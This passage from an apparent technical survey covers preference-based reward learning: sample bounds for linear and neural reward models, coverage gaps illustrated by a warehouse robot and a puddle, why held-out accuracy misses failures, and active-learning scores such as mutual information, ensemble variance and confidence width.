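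For six features and an error of 0.01, the underlying count is 5 × log₂(√5/0.02), or about 34 questions, and halving the error adds only five more. Random questions are less efficient, even when they cover the space well. With two features, each noise-free answer shows whether the weight on the first is above or below some threshold. If the thresholds are random, n answers narrow the weight down to an interval of about 2/n, so reaching a width of 0.01 takes about 200 answers, compared with seven for bisection.

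Noisy answers remove most of this advantage. The algorithm must now ask each question many times and go by the majority. The number of questions is of the order of

ln(1/δ) / (p₀ − 1/2)²

where p₀ is the probability that a person picks the better of two items whose rewards differ by ε/√(m − 1). Ge and colleagues describe this as much better than the passive bound. For small errors under the Bradley-Terry model, however, 1/(p₀ − 1/2)² is about 16(m − 1)/ε². Halving the error then takes four times as many questions, just as it does with random comparisons that cover every direction.

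When answers are noisy, the remaining advantage of active learning is that its error bound does not depend on the coverage factor c. If one direction has a mean squared feature difference of 0.002 in the random data, the passive bound allows an error √500 (about 22) times as large as it would with a value of 1. An active learner can ask about that direction directly, but only if it can construct a pair with the required feature difference, which is hard when the items are video clips instead of vectors. The analysis also assumes that repeated answers are independent, but a person who sees the same pair 100 times will tend to repeat her first answer.

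### A constant gap under uniform sampling

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that random sampling can fail because of missing coverage. The learner draws a *context* at random, such as a prompt for a chatbot or a position from which a robot has to choose its next move, and asks a person to compare two actions in it. It fits a linear reward by maximum likelihood, then chooses the action with the highest estimated reward in each context. For some problem and some number of samples T, this learner has a large suboptimality gap with high probability.

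The construction has N contexts, two actions and two features. In N − 1 "good" contexts, the better action's features minus the worse action's are (1, 0). In the one "bad" context, the difference is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), where α is their length, so the better action scores α/2 higher in every context.

Suppose none of the T samples comes from the bad context and the person picks the better action every time. Every answer is then evidence for a large first weight, and none gives any information about the second. If the learner restricts the weights to a length of at most α, the most probable weights are (α, 0). These rank the actions correctly in every good context. In the bad context, they score the better action α/2 lower than the worse one, so the learner picks the worse one and loses α/2.

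The probability of missing the bad context is (1 − 1/N)ᵀ. Das and colleagues set α = 2 ln(N − 1), which makes the person pick the better action with probability 1 − 1/N in each comparison. The probability that both things happen is therefore

(1 − 1/N)²ᵀ ≥ 1 − 2T/N

With N = 10,000 and T = 500, this is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90. The length α is 18.4, which gives the following reward differences between the better and the worse action:

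| Contexts | Feature difference | True reward difference | Learned reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,999 good | (1, 0) | 9.2 | 18.4 |
| 1 bad | (−1/2, √3/2) | 9.2 | −9.2 |

One comparison in the bad context would almost certainly have corrected the ranking. The covariance bound shows the same weakness. In this construction, the mean squared feature difference in the worst-covered direction is about 0.75/N, so the guaranteed error there is about 115 times the average error.

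The gap of 9.2 is large partly because Das and colleagues measure it at the worst context. Zhu and colleagues average over all 10,000 contexts, so they would report a loss of about 0.0009. Which measure is right depends on how often the bad context comes up in use. If it is as rare as in the sampling distribution, the loss hardly matters unless it is catastrophic. If it makes up a tenth of cases, the average loss is 0.92.

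The reward scale in the proof is also extreme. The length of the true weights grows with ln N, and at N = 10,000 the person makes only one mistake in 10,000 answers. But the failure does not depend on this scale. If α is 2, the person picks the better action 73% of the time, and 500 answers give a good estimate of the first weight, which is 1. With probability about 0.95, none of those answers comes from the bad context, so they give no information about the second weight. An algorithm that prefers small weights will then set the second weight to zero and again choose wrongly in the bad context, with a gap of 1.

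The theorem applies when T is much smaller than N. If N is fixed and T grows, random sampling eventually finds the bad context and the gap closes. Das and colleagues prove that the gap of their active learning method, which selects the feature differences that earlier comparisons cover worst, falls roughly as 1/√T. But their bound contains the factor √(κd/T), where κ grows exponentially with the length of the weights. In the construction above, κ is about 100 million, so this factor is about 630 at T = 500, while the gap cannot exceed 9.2. The method would do well here because it would sample the bad context by its second comparison, but the bound is too loose to show this.

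### From a list of contexts to a continuous space

Das and colleagues remark that if T exceeds N, one can collect data for every context. This is impossible in a continuous space, because no finite data set includes every point. The rest of the argument still holds if a region of probability p replaces the bad context and p replaces 1/N, provided that all contexts in the region have the bad feature difference and all others have the good one. For the puddle, with p = 0.001, 500 samples all miss the region with probability 0.61.

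Drawing a context first also makes comparisons within a rare region more common. Each question then compares two moves from the same random position, which is in the puddle once in 1,000 times. About 3,000 questions give a 95% chance of at least one comparison inside the puddle. If the two positions were drawn independently, it would take about 3 million. Pairing actions by context is therefore better for ranking actions within a rare region, but it seldom compares the puddle with dry floor.

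The abrupt jump between the two kinds of context is less likely in a continuous space. If the features change continuously with position, some positions between the good and bad contexts must have intermediate feature differences, and a comparison at any of them gives some information about the second weight. Suppose the change happens over a 20 cm rim around the puddle. The puddle and rim together cover 0.45 square metres, so the chance that 500 samples all miss the informative area falls from 0.61 to 0.10. There is no such rim if the puddle has a sharp edge or if the feature only records whether the wheels are wet.

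At the other extreme, if a region has zero probability, the worst-case gap never closes, while the average gap is exactly zero. Missing a single point is harmless in most applications, but missing a whole ramp because it was closed during data collection is a problem that the average gap doesn't show.

### Flexible reward models

Both the puddle's rim and the two-feature construction rely on a linear reward, in which an answer about one place adjusts a weight that applies everywhere. A neural network does not have to share information in this way. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) analyse such models in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, assuming that the reward is bounded and smooth rather than linear. The smoothness β is roughly the number of times the reward can be differentiated before it becomes irregular, and β = 1 corresponds to a reward with bounded slope.

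They split the error into two parts. A small network cannot represent the true reward closely, while a large one fits the noise in the answers. They let the depth of the network grow with the number of comparisons N so as to balance the two. The squared error, averaged over the distribution of states, then falls at the rate

N^(−β/(d + 2β))

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input dimensions.

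This is slower than the standard rate for ordinary regression, where the learner sees noisy values of the function itself and the squared error falls as N^(−2β/(d + 2β)). No method can guarantee a faster rate from smoothness alone. The table shows how many times more data each rate requires to halve the squared error when β = 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. The linear column assumes that the comparisons cover every feature direction.

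| Dimensions | Linear reward | Standard regression rate | Luo and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 2 | 16 | 256 |
| 8 | 2 | 32 | 1,024 |

The last column may be too pessimistic, because it comes from an upper bound and real networks may learn faster. Luo and colleagues bound the noise by its largest possible effect on any network in the class, which usually gives slower rates than necessary. Sun and colleagues obtain a bound that matches the standard regression rate in its most favourable case. But their bound is on the error in the predicted preference probabilities, which is an easier target, and their theorem assumes that training comes close to the best possible fit. Even at the standard rate, extra dimensions greatly increase the number of comparisons needed, so a designer who can reduce eight inputs to two relevant ones gains more than almost any sampling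 scheme could offer.

Converting reward error into a bound on the suboptimality gap increases the amount of data needed. Without further assumptions, Luo and colleagues bound the gap by the cube root of the squared error. Halving that bound takes an eightfold reduction in squared error and, in two dimensions, 4,096 times the data. Less data is needed if the best action is usually clearly better than the alternatives, because a moderately wrong reward then still leads to the right choice. In the limit of very clear preferences, the bound is proportional to the squared error, and halving it in two dimensions takes 16 times the data.

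The same theorem gives a looser bound on the reward error when preferences are clearer, because the bound contains the inverse of s(1 − s) at the largest reward, as in the linear results. In simulations with ten-dimensional states and about 16,000 training comparisons, Luo and colleagues found that the loss increased when more of the answers were close to coin flips. Networks of many sizes did almost equally well, so the exact depth in the theorem matters little. They tested only on states from the training distribution.

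The theorem's coverage condition concerns actions, not regions of the state space. People must compare the actions often enough, directly or through a chain of other actions, to put them all on one scale. Luo and colleagues say they require this because the greedy policy fails in the four-action problem. A data set can meet the condition without including any state in the puddle, because comparisons are counted across all states together.

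The error averaged over states can then be small even when the error in the puddle is large. If a network gives one action a reward that is wrong by 6 units throughout the puddle and is perfect elsewhere, its squared error is 0.001 × 36 = 0.036. Any bound above that figure therefore allows the network to miss the penalty completely. To ensure that the error in the puddle is at most 1 unit on average, the bound would have to fall to 0.001, a 36-fold reduction. At the standard rate, this takes about 1,300 times the data in two dimensions and 1.7 million times in six. A sharp edge raises the bound further. The theorem assumes a continuous reward, and a reward that drops by 6 units over one centimetre is continuous, but its slope is 600 units per metre, and the bound grows with the slope.

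## Deciding which regions matter and checking whether the data cover them

A reward model that is wrong about the puddle does no harm if the robot never drives there. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted a reward model in a simple grid world, using the true reward directly instead of comparisons. Adding a second goal block distorted the model's outputs, but an agent trained on them still learned a good policy. The study attributes such successes partly to luck. In another case, the learned reward would have sent the agent towards an object that destroys the goal.

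### The critical set

Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, identify which errors change behaviour in a related problem. A controller ranks the actions in each state, and a learner must find out which actions lead to failure so that the controller can avoid them. The *critical set* contains the actions that make an avoidable failure unavoidable and that the controller ranks at least as high as the best safe action. They prove that a learned constraint that permits the best safe actions gives the right behaviour if and only if it rules out the whole critical set. The constraint can permit other dangerous actions because the controller never picks them.

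One test of this used a toy hovering craft with one state variable and one action variable. After 196 samples and four failures, the controller's actions differed from the best safe ones by an average of 2% of the action range, although the learned constraint excluded 43% of the safe set. When the controller picked actions at random instead, every dangerous action was critical, and the learner had to map almost the whole safe set.

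Suppose the direct route to the loading dock earns 0.5 more units of reward than the detour, before a penalty of 6 for driving through the puddle. Any learned penalty above 0.5 makes the robot take the detour, so estimates of 2 and 20 lead to the same route. The most useful question is then whether the direct route is better than the detour, because the robot will have to choose between them.

The analogy is limited because Massiani and colleagues' controller has a known objective, whereas here the objective is learned. A puddle in a far corner becomes critical if the reward model gives it a falsely high reward, so nobody can list all the critical regions in advance.

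Massiani and colleagues also warn that the critical set changes with the policy. If the dock moves to another wall, a different puddle may lie on the shortest route. The list of regions therefore needs revising whenever the task or the policy changes. One way to find candidate regions is to train the robot in simulation with a hazard's penalty set to zero. If the robot then drives through the hazard, the penalty matters.

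### Why held-out accuracy misses the gap

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same distribution as the training data. In the warehouse, about two of every 1,000 random pairs touch the puddle, so a model that gets all of them wrong loses only about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. With 1,000 test pairs and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about one percentage point, five times the loss. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take 90,000 pairs.

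The policy visits states in different proportions from the test set. If its new route always crosses the puddle, an error that affects 0.2% of test pairs affects every trip. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that held-out accuracy is not enough, because optimisation pushes the policy towards particular parts of the output space, and the reward model has to be reliable there.

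### Reward models that passed the test and failed in use

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. They generated trajectories by adding varying amounts of random action to an expert policy, and labeled the comparisons with the true reward. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 separate trajectories. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, with three runs of each.

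| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm's tip to a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so the training algorithm was not at fault. In the feeding task, the failing policy's total was 277 and the successful policy's was 124. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance to the mouth predicted the answers about as well as the absolute distance. The policy then earned extra learned reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head, where the data had few states. In the reaching task, fast spinning correlated slightly with reward in the data, and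 the policy spun the arm far faster than any training trajectory had.

On the reaching task, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true return fell from −13 to −43, compared with −6 for the expert. The success rate rose only from 4% to 10%.

A larger network also did better only on the training distribution. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between each learned reward and the true one using EPIC, which ignores differences that can't change the best policy. On the training states, the larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than the smaller network's (0.21 against 0.23), but on the states that the policy visited, it was further away (0.71 against 0.60).

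Poor coverage was only one cause of these failures. Performance on itch scratching improved drastically once the reward model received a feature recording whether a scratch had taken place, which suggests the network could not construct this feature from the raw inputs.

A reward model's accuracy partly predicts how well the resulting policy will perform. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten language-model reward models on data with different shares of the answers flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 pairs. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 when PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained the policy. Models with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite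 different quality. The errors came from flipped answers spread over the whole data set, so the correlation may be weaker when the errors are concentrated in one uncovered region.

### Counting comparisons in each region

The simplest check is to write a rule that identifies items in a named region, then count the comparisons between an item inside the region and one outside it, and the comparisons between two items inside it. If there are none of the first kind, the region's rank is a guess.

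The count should also include the separate trajectories behind the comparisons. Tien and colleagues' 52,326 comparisons are all the possible pairs of 324 trajectories, so each trajectory appears in 323 comparisons. A region that only one trajectory crossed could therefore appear in hundreds of mixed comparisons that all contain the same few states.

Counting misses regions that nobody named, including unusual combinations of ordinary features. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses grid tasks in which the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents go straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success. Counts by position would not reveal the problem, because the data cover both the goal and the rest of the grid but contain no examples of still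 water away from the goal. In a version with lava, standard reward learning gave an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8 over five runs, because some of the learned rewards led the agent to pursue the wrong goal.

### Testing each region separately

A stratified test measures accuracy within each region instead of pooling all pairs. Random sampling would need about 50,000 comparisons to produce 100 with one item in the puddle and one outside it, so the tester has to construct these pairs deliberately. If the model ranks 60 out of 60 such pairs correctly, its error rate on them is below 5% with 95% confidence.

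Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three robot reward models against human rankings of real robot videos covering seven types of task. Accuracy was 72% to 77% on picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% on using tools, where guessing would give 50%. They blame training data that consist mostly of successful attempts. In one example, a robot knocks a lid into a bowl that it was told to avoid, and all three models still give the attempt a high reward, a fault that a test set made only of successes would not reveal.

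Pooled scores hide similar differences in language models. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the top reward model averaged 84% over six domains, but it scored 98% on recognising answers that stay on topic and 66% on checking whether answers follow precise instructions.

Accuracy within a region still measures only whether the model orders items correctly. A reward model that gives the puddle a penalty of 0.1 ranks every wet position below every dry one, yet the robot takes the wet route to save 0.5. The test should therefore include the trade-offs the policy will face. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy best predicted the outcome of PPO when the test paired highly ranked responses with middling ones rather than poor ones.

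They also found that testing by category can be less informative under PPO. When the reward model only picked among finished responses, its accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with performance on mathematics. Under PPO, the correlation was 0.15, possibly because training on one kind of prompt affects performance on others.

### Looking for missing feature directions

Two features may each vary a lot in the data but always together, as when every fast route is also dry. The covariance matrix of the feature differences, which also appears in the error bound for linear rewards, shows this, but region counts do not. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a direction in feature space, and its eigenvalue is the mean squared feature difference in that direction. If speed and dryness always differ by the same amount, the direction in which speed increases and dryness decreases equally has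 an eigenvalue of zero.

Multiplying an eigenvalue by the number of comparisons shows roughly how much data its direction has received. For a feature that is 1 in the puddle and 0 elsewhere, the eigenvalue is about 0.002, so 1,000 random comparisons contain about as much data on the puddle as two comparisons with a difference of 1. Many people standardise each feature to unit variance before fitting a model, which hides this shortage because it divides the puddle's feature difference by 0.045 and raises its mean square to 1. Scaling each feature by the range it will have in use is safer.

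A small eigenvalue is harmless if the policy never varies in that direction. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines a coverage number C as the largest ratio, in any direction, of the policy's feature variance to the data's. If a new policy spent half its time in the puddle, its variance on the puddle feature would be 0.25, compared with 0.001 for random positions, so C would be at least 250. In the paper's worst-case bound, the number of comparisons needed from a fixed source grows in proportion to C.

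C compares variances, so it can miss a policy that always stays in the puddle, because that feature never varies under the policy. Zhu and colleagues' coverage coefficient uses the policy's average features, so it would detect this case.

None of these numbers can show that the model lacks a feature. When Tien and colleagues hid the state of the food from the reward model in the feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. For a neural network, one can calculate the covariance from the last hidden layer, but a network trained on data without puddles may represent wet and dry floor identically.

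### Measuring the distance to labelled states

Another check measures how far each state from the policy's intended use is from the nearest state in any comparison. Distances grow with dimension, so the check needs a baseline. With 2,000 labelled positions on the warehouse floor, the nearest one is typically 11 cm away. With 2,000 labelled states in the six-dimensional version, the nearest one is at least a fifth of a coordinate's range away, even for states from the training distribution. Held-out training states provide the baseline, and the check is whether the policy's states are further from the data than they are.

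This check detects large gaps, such as a ramp that was closed during data collection, without anyone having to name them. It is poor at detecting small hazards with sharp edges. A wet position 10 cm inside the puddle's edge may have a dry labelled neighbour 11 cm away, so it appears as well covered as the rest of the floor. Including water depth in the distance measure would solve this, but someone would first have to suspect that water matters.

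Tien and colleagues used a related method that doesn't require choosing a distance measure. They trained a classifier to distinguish the states and actions in the reward model's training data from those the policy produced, then used its outputs to estimate the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. In the feeding task, hiding the food raised the estimate from 4.7 to 45.7. Smaller differences in the estimate were less consistent. Noisy answers made reward learning worse but raised the estimate in only three of four comparisons. Disagreement among several reward models, which active learners use to choose questions, is another possible warning sign.

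### Optimising the reward and judging the behaviour

The most direct check is to freeze the reward model, train a new policy on it from scratch, and have people judge what the policy does. This can find failures that nobody thought to list, such as the spinning arm. For the warehouse, the check should run in simulation, since a failure on the real floor would destroy the motors.

One training run is not enough, because new agents can differ as widely as those in the two-room world did. McKinney and colleagues trained five new agents on each of ten learned rewards per setting for their running robot. People also have to watch enough behaviour from each agent. If a policy drives through the puddle on one trip in 100, they need to watch about 300 trips for a 95% chance of seeing this happen at least once.

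The result also depends on how long the policy trains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human preferences to correct faulty reward functions, then trained new policies on the corrected versions. These policies did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but the glucose policy got worse with substantially longer training. The study recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. If the real policy will train for longer, the policy used in the check should also train for longer.

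The check should also start from the same kind of policy as the final system. Malik and colleagues found that a language model's performance could drop significantly when its reward model came from a different model family, even when that reward model had a high benchmark score.

A bad policy can have causes other than a gap in the data. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal rewards to the outputs the policy tends to produce. To separate the causes, one can compare the learned reward for the bad policy with the learned reward for behaviour known to be good. If the bad policy scores higher, the reward model is wrong. With Tien and colleagues' largest data set for a simulated running robot, the learned policy scored 190 and the expert scored 816,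 so they attributed the poor performance to the training algorithm.

Adding the failures to the training data may not be enough to fix the reward model. Tien and colleagues repeatedly took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old trajectories, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, test error was very low, but the policies still performed poorly.

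*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this kind of check as expensive, noisy and sensitive to the choice of training algorithm. It also points out that human approval is both the training signal and the test, so the same error can affect both. A rater who can't see the water in a video will approve of the wet route in training and again in testing. A moisture sensor on the wheels would measure wetness independently of what the rater noticed.

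## How active learning chooses comparisons from a pool

When the warehouse robot's comparisons are chosen at random, 499 out of every 500 don't involve the puddle. Active learning avoids asking the person most of these. An algorithm generates a large *candidate pool* of pairs, estimates how much it would learn from the answer to each one, and shows the person only the pairs with the highest estimates.

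### The selection loop

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) describes this loop for a robot whose reward is linear in known features. A simulator produces a pool of random pairs of trajectories. The algorithm then draws 1,000 weight vectors that are plausible given the answers so far, uses them to score every pair, and shows the person the highest-scoring pairs. For each answer, the algorithm multiplies the probability of every weight vector by the probability of that answer under that vector. The loop then restarts with a new draw of weight vectors.

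The size of the pool varies. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) drew 500,000 pairs once and reused them in every round. Lee and colleagues drew new candidates from the replay buffer at each feedback session, for a policy that was still learning.

Ideally, the algorithm would plan the whole sequence of questions in advance, allowing for every possible answer. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which presents a software library of these methods, notes that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently. Practical methods therefore plan only one question ahead, and they differ mainly in how they score each candidate.

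### Volume removal and mutual information

Suppose only two reward functions are still plausible, and they are equally likely. The puddle is 4 units worse than dry floor in the first and 8 units worse in the second. In both, ramming a shelf is 6 units worse than dry floor. For any pair of items A and B, each reward function gives a probability that the person will prefer A. Let P̄ be the average of these two probabilities.

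Volume removal treats the plausible reward functions as a cloud with a total weight of 1. If the person chooses A, each reward function keeps a share of its weight equal to the probability it gave to A, so the cloud loses 1 − P̄ in total. If she chooses B, the cloud loses P̄. Bıyık and Sadigh score a pair by the smaller of the two losses:

volume removed = min(P̄, 1 − P̄)

Another version uses the expected loss, which is 2P̄(1 − P̄). Both versions reward pairs for which the two answers look equally likely.

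However, P̄ is also 0.5 when the two items are identical. Every reward function then predicts that the two items are equally likely to be chosen, so the answer gives no evidence for one reward function over another. According to *APReL*, volume removal often selects pairs of very similar trajectories in practice.

Mutual information corrects this by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain even if the algorithm knew the true reward:

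mutual information = H(P̄) − average of H(P) over the plausible reward functions

Here H(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) is the entropy of an answer in bits, which is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The score is high when the reward functions each assign a high probability to one answer but disagree about which, so it favours questions that the person can answer but whose answers the algorithm can't predict.

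The table applies both scores to three comparisons, using the two reward functions above. Its last column is the variance of the two predictions.

| Comparison | Predicted chance of preferring the first item | Volume removed | Mutual information (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor and dry floor | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry floor and puddle | 0.982 and 0.9997 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.00008 |
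| Ramming a shelf and puddle | 0.12 and 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.145 |

Volume removal doesn't distinguish the first comparison from the third, although the first is worthless. Comparing the puddle with dry floor scores low on every measure because, under both reward functions, the person should choose dry floor. Comparing the puddle with ramming a shelf gives about 60 times as much information, but a random pool contains few such pairs. If the person prefers ramming the shelf, the probability of the second reward function rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

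### Disagreement in an ensemble

A neural network has thousands of weights or more, so it is hard to draw plausible weight vectors directly. The usual substitute is an *ensemble*, a handful of networks that start from different random weights and train on the same answers. A pair's score is then the variance of the networks' predictions, as in the last column of the table.

Variance gives less weight than mutual information to disagreements between confident predictions. Its score for the comparison with the shelf is about 1,900 times its score for the comparison with dry floor, while the ratio under mutual information is 60. An ensemble can also supply the predictions for mutual information, but five networks, a common number, give only a rough estimate of what is plausible.

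Another score, which takes less compute, is the entropy of a single network's prediction. Like volume removal, it has the flaw of giving the maximum score to a pair of identical items. Even so, entropy did well in Lee and colleagues' test on a simulated four-legged robot.

None of these scores depends on what the robot will do with the reward. *APReL* includes two that do. One searches for two plausible reward functions that disagree, finds the best trajectory under each, and asks the person to compare those trajectories. The other searches for two reward functions such that acting on one would earn much less reward if the other were true. For example, the direct route to the loading dock might earn 0.5 more than the detour before any puddle penalty. If penalties of 0.2 and 6 are both plausible, the direct route is best under the first and the detour is best under the second, so the person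 compares those two routes.

### Confidence width

Active Preference Optimization, the method of Das and colleagues, scores pairs without sampling any reward functions. For a candidate with feature difference z, the score is

width = √(zᵀV⁻¹z), where V = λI + the sum of zₛzₛᵀ over all comparisons asked so far

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is a regularisation constant that keeps V invertible. The width is proportional to the uncertainty in the predicted reward difference between the two items. It is large when z points in a direction that earlier comparisons did not cover.

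Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and all 100 comparisons so far had the feature difference (1, 0). The matrix V is then diagonal, with entries 1 + 100 = 101 and 1. The width is √(1/101), or about 0.10, for another comparison with difference (1, 0), and √(1/1) = 1 for one with difference (0, 1), so the algorithm chooses the comparison in the uncovered direction. One such comparison lowers the width there to √(1/2), or about 0.71, and ten lower it to about 0.30. If the pool contains only these two kinds of comparison, the algorithm will choose about 100 of the second kind before returning to the first.

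The same calculation shows how the method avoids the failure that Das and colleagues prove for random sampling. After 100 comparisons in good contexts, the feature difference in the bad context, (−1/2, √3/2), has a width of 0.87, nearly nine times the width for another good context.

This is the practical version of the method. The theoretical version multiplies each term zₛzₛᵀ by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the answer. This factor is at most 1/4, so the width for (1, 0) after 100 comparisons is at least √(1/26), or 0.20. If the current model predicts a reward difference of 4 in every comparison, the width is 0.60, because such predictable answers provide little information. Das and colleagues drop the factor because updating the matrix with it takes more computation.

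Dropping it makes V depend only on which pairs the person has seen, not on her answers. If the features stay fixed, a planner could list all the questions before she answers the first one. This is convenient when many raters work in parallel, but the search cannot adapt to surprising answers.

The width also depends on the units of the features. Suppose the second feature is the depth of the water in metres. For a puddle 2 cm deep, the difference from dry floor is (0, 0.02) and the width is 0.02, below 0.10. The algorithm would select another 2,400 comparisons on the first feature before it selected the puddle comparison. If depth were in centimetres, the width would be 2, and the algorithm would select the puddle comparison next.

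### A criterion for getting the order right

Selecting pairs by width comes from classical experimental design. A *G-optimal* design chooses questions to minimise the largest width over all pairs, and a *D-optimal* design minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid around the weights. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that neither criterion fits preference learning. They want the reward model to rank the two items of every pair in the pool correctly, so uncertainty about a reward difference matters only while it leaves the sign in doubt.

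Suppose we estimate that dry floor is better than the puddle by 6 ± 4 units, and that one dry route is better than another by 0.3 ± 0.5 units. The first interval is much wider, so a G-optimal method would choose the puddle comparison, even though that interval runs from 2 to 10 and the order is already clear. The interval for the two routes runs from −0.2 to 0.8, so either route could be better.

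Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm picks the pair with the highest value of

D − |estimated reward difference|

where D is half the length of the confidence interval. This is the distance by which the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. The score is 4 − 6 = −2 for the puddle and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for the routes, so the algorithm asks about the routes.

They prove that the difference can be large. Suppose there are d pairs with independent features, and the true reward difference is ε in one pair and 1 in the others. Up to logarithmic factors, choosing by width takes on the order of d/ε² answers, because it keeps refining its estimates for every pair until the hardest one is settled. Their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these are 10,000 and 200.

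The second algorithm plans the questions together, choosing what share goes to each pair so as to minimise the largest ratio of width to true reward difference. A pair whose rewards differ by 6 units can then have a width 12 times that of a pair whose rewards differ by 0.5. Since the true differences are unknown, the algorithm starts with a G-optimal round, then alternates between estimating the differences and planning new questions. It drops each pair once the sign of its difference is clear. At the end, it repeats every question from the later rounds and fits the final model only to the new answers, because the confidence bound isn't valid for questions chosen using earlier answers. This roughly doubles the number of questions in those rounds.

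Zhao and Jun prove that the main term in the number of answers is close to the minimum that any reliable method needs. The gap depends on the largest reward difference in the pool. If that difference is 6 units, the main term could be about 50 times their lower bound, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The objection to width is sound if the goal is to rank pairs, but a robot often also needs to know how large the differences are. Whether a risky shortcut is worth taking, for example, depends on how much worse the puddle is. Zhao and Jun's rule would stop selecting comparisons that involve the puddle before this is known. A designer can correct for this by adding pairs whose order depends on the size of the gap, such as the puddle against ramming a shelf.

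The rule also uses most of its questions on near ties, where a mistake has almost no effect on the robot's performance. Zhao and Jun reply that the suboptimality gap measures only the choice of the best option, whereas a reward model should also rank the rest. Their proofs assume that no pair is exactly tied. In the warehouse, nearly every random pair consists of two equally good positions. If the model includes position among its features, the intervals for these pairs will shrink but still include zero, and the algorithm will keep selecting them.

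### Tracking uncertainty in a neural reward model

Both the width and the sampled weight vectors work best with a few features. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. With 17 inputs, such a network has 5,377 weights, and a matrix describing their joint uncertainty has about 29 million entries. Zhou and Biyik instead track uncertainty in only 200 directions, which takes a matrix of 40,000 entries.

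To find the directions, they train the network on a small initial set of comparisons and record its weights as they change. A singular value decomposition then extracts the main directions of this movement, which become the columns of a matrix A. Every network they consider has the weights

θ = Az + θ*

where θ* is the result of the initial training and z is a vector of 200 numbers. The algorithm only has to learn z.

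Its belief about z is a normal distribution with a mean and a covariance matrix. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, updates both. The filter approximates the Bradley-Terry probability by a straight line around the current mean, so that the update has an exact formula. In one dimension, let z be the reward difference between two items, with mean 0 and variance 1. The predicted probability is 0.5, its slope is 0.25, and the variance of a coin-flip answer is 0.25. If the person prefers the first item, then

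- gain = 1 × 0.25 / (0.25² × 1 + 0.25) = 0.8
- new mean = 0 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4
- new variance = 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.8

To choose the next question, the algorithm draws 100 values of z, turns each into a full network, and uses the networks' predictions to calculate the mutual information of every pair in the pool. Its update uses only the latest answer, whereas an ensemble retrains several networks on all the answers. Zhou and Biyik report that their method ran about five times faster.

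The method assumes that plausible rewards cluster around a single centre, so Zhou and Biyik recommend it for learning from one person rather than from a crowd with conflicting preferences. They also say it is unclear whether the method will work for reward models as large as language models.

The choice of directions also affects coverage. If no initial comparison involved the puddle, the 200 directions may include none that changes the reward of wet floor relative to dry floor. Every sampled network would then give the puddle nearly the same reward, and comparisons involving it would score close to zero. Zhou and Biyik also test random directions, which do not depend on initial comparisons and worked about as well once there were enough of them. However, random directions do not guarantee that the puddle's reward can vary either.

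### Choosing several questions at once

Asking one question at a time makes the person wait while the algorithm updates its estimates and scores the pool again, and it prevents several raters from working in parallel. Most systems therefore select questions in batches, often of about ten. The ten highest-scoring questions tend to be near-duplicates, such as ten comparisons of the same wet spot with neighbouring patches of dry floor. Finding the exact best batch is infeasible because there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten pairs from a shortlist of 200.

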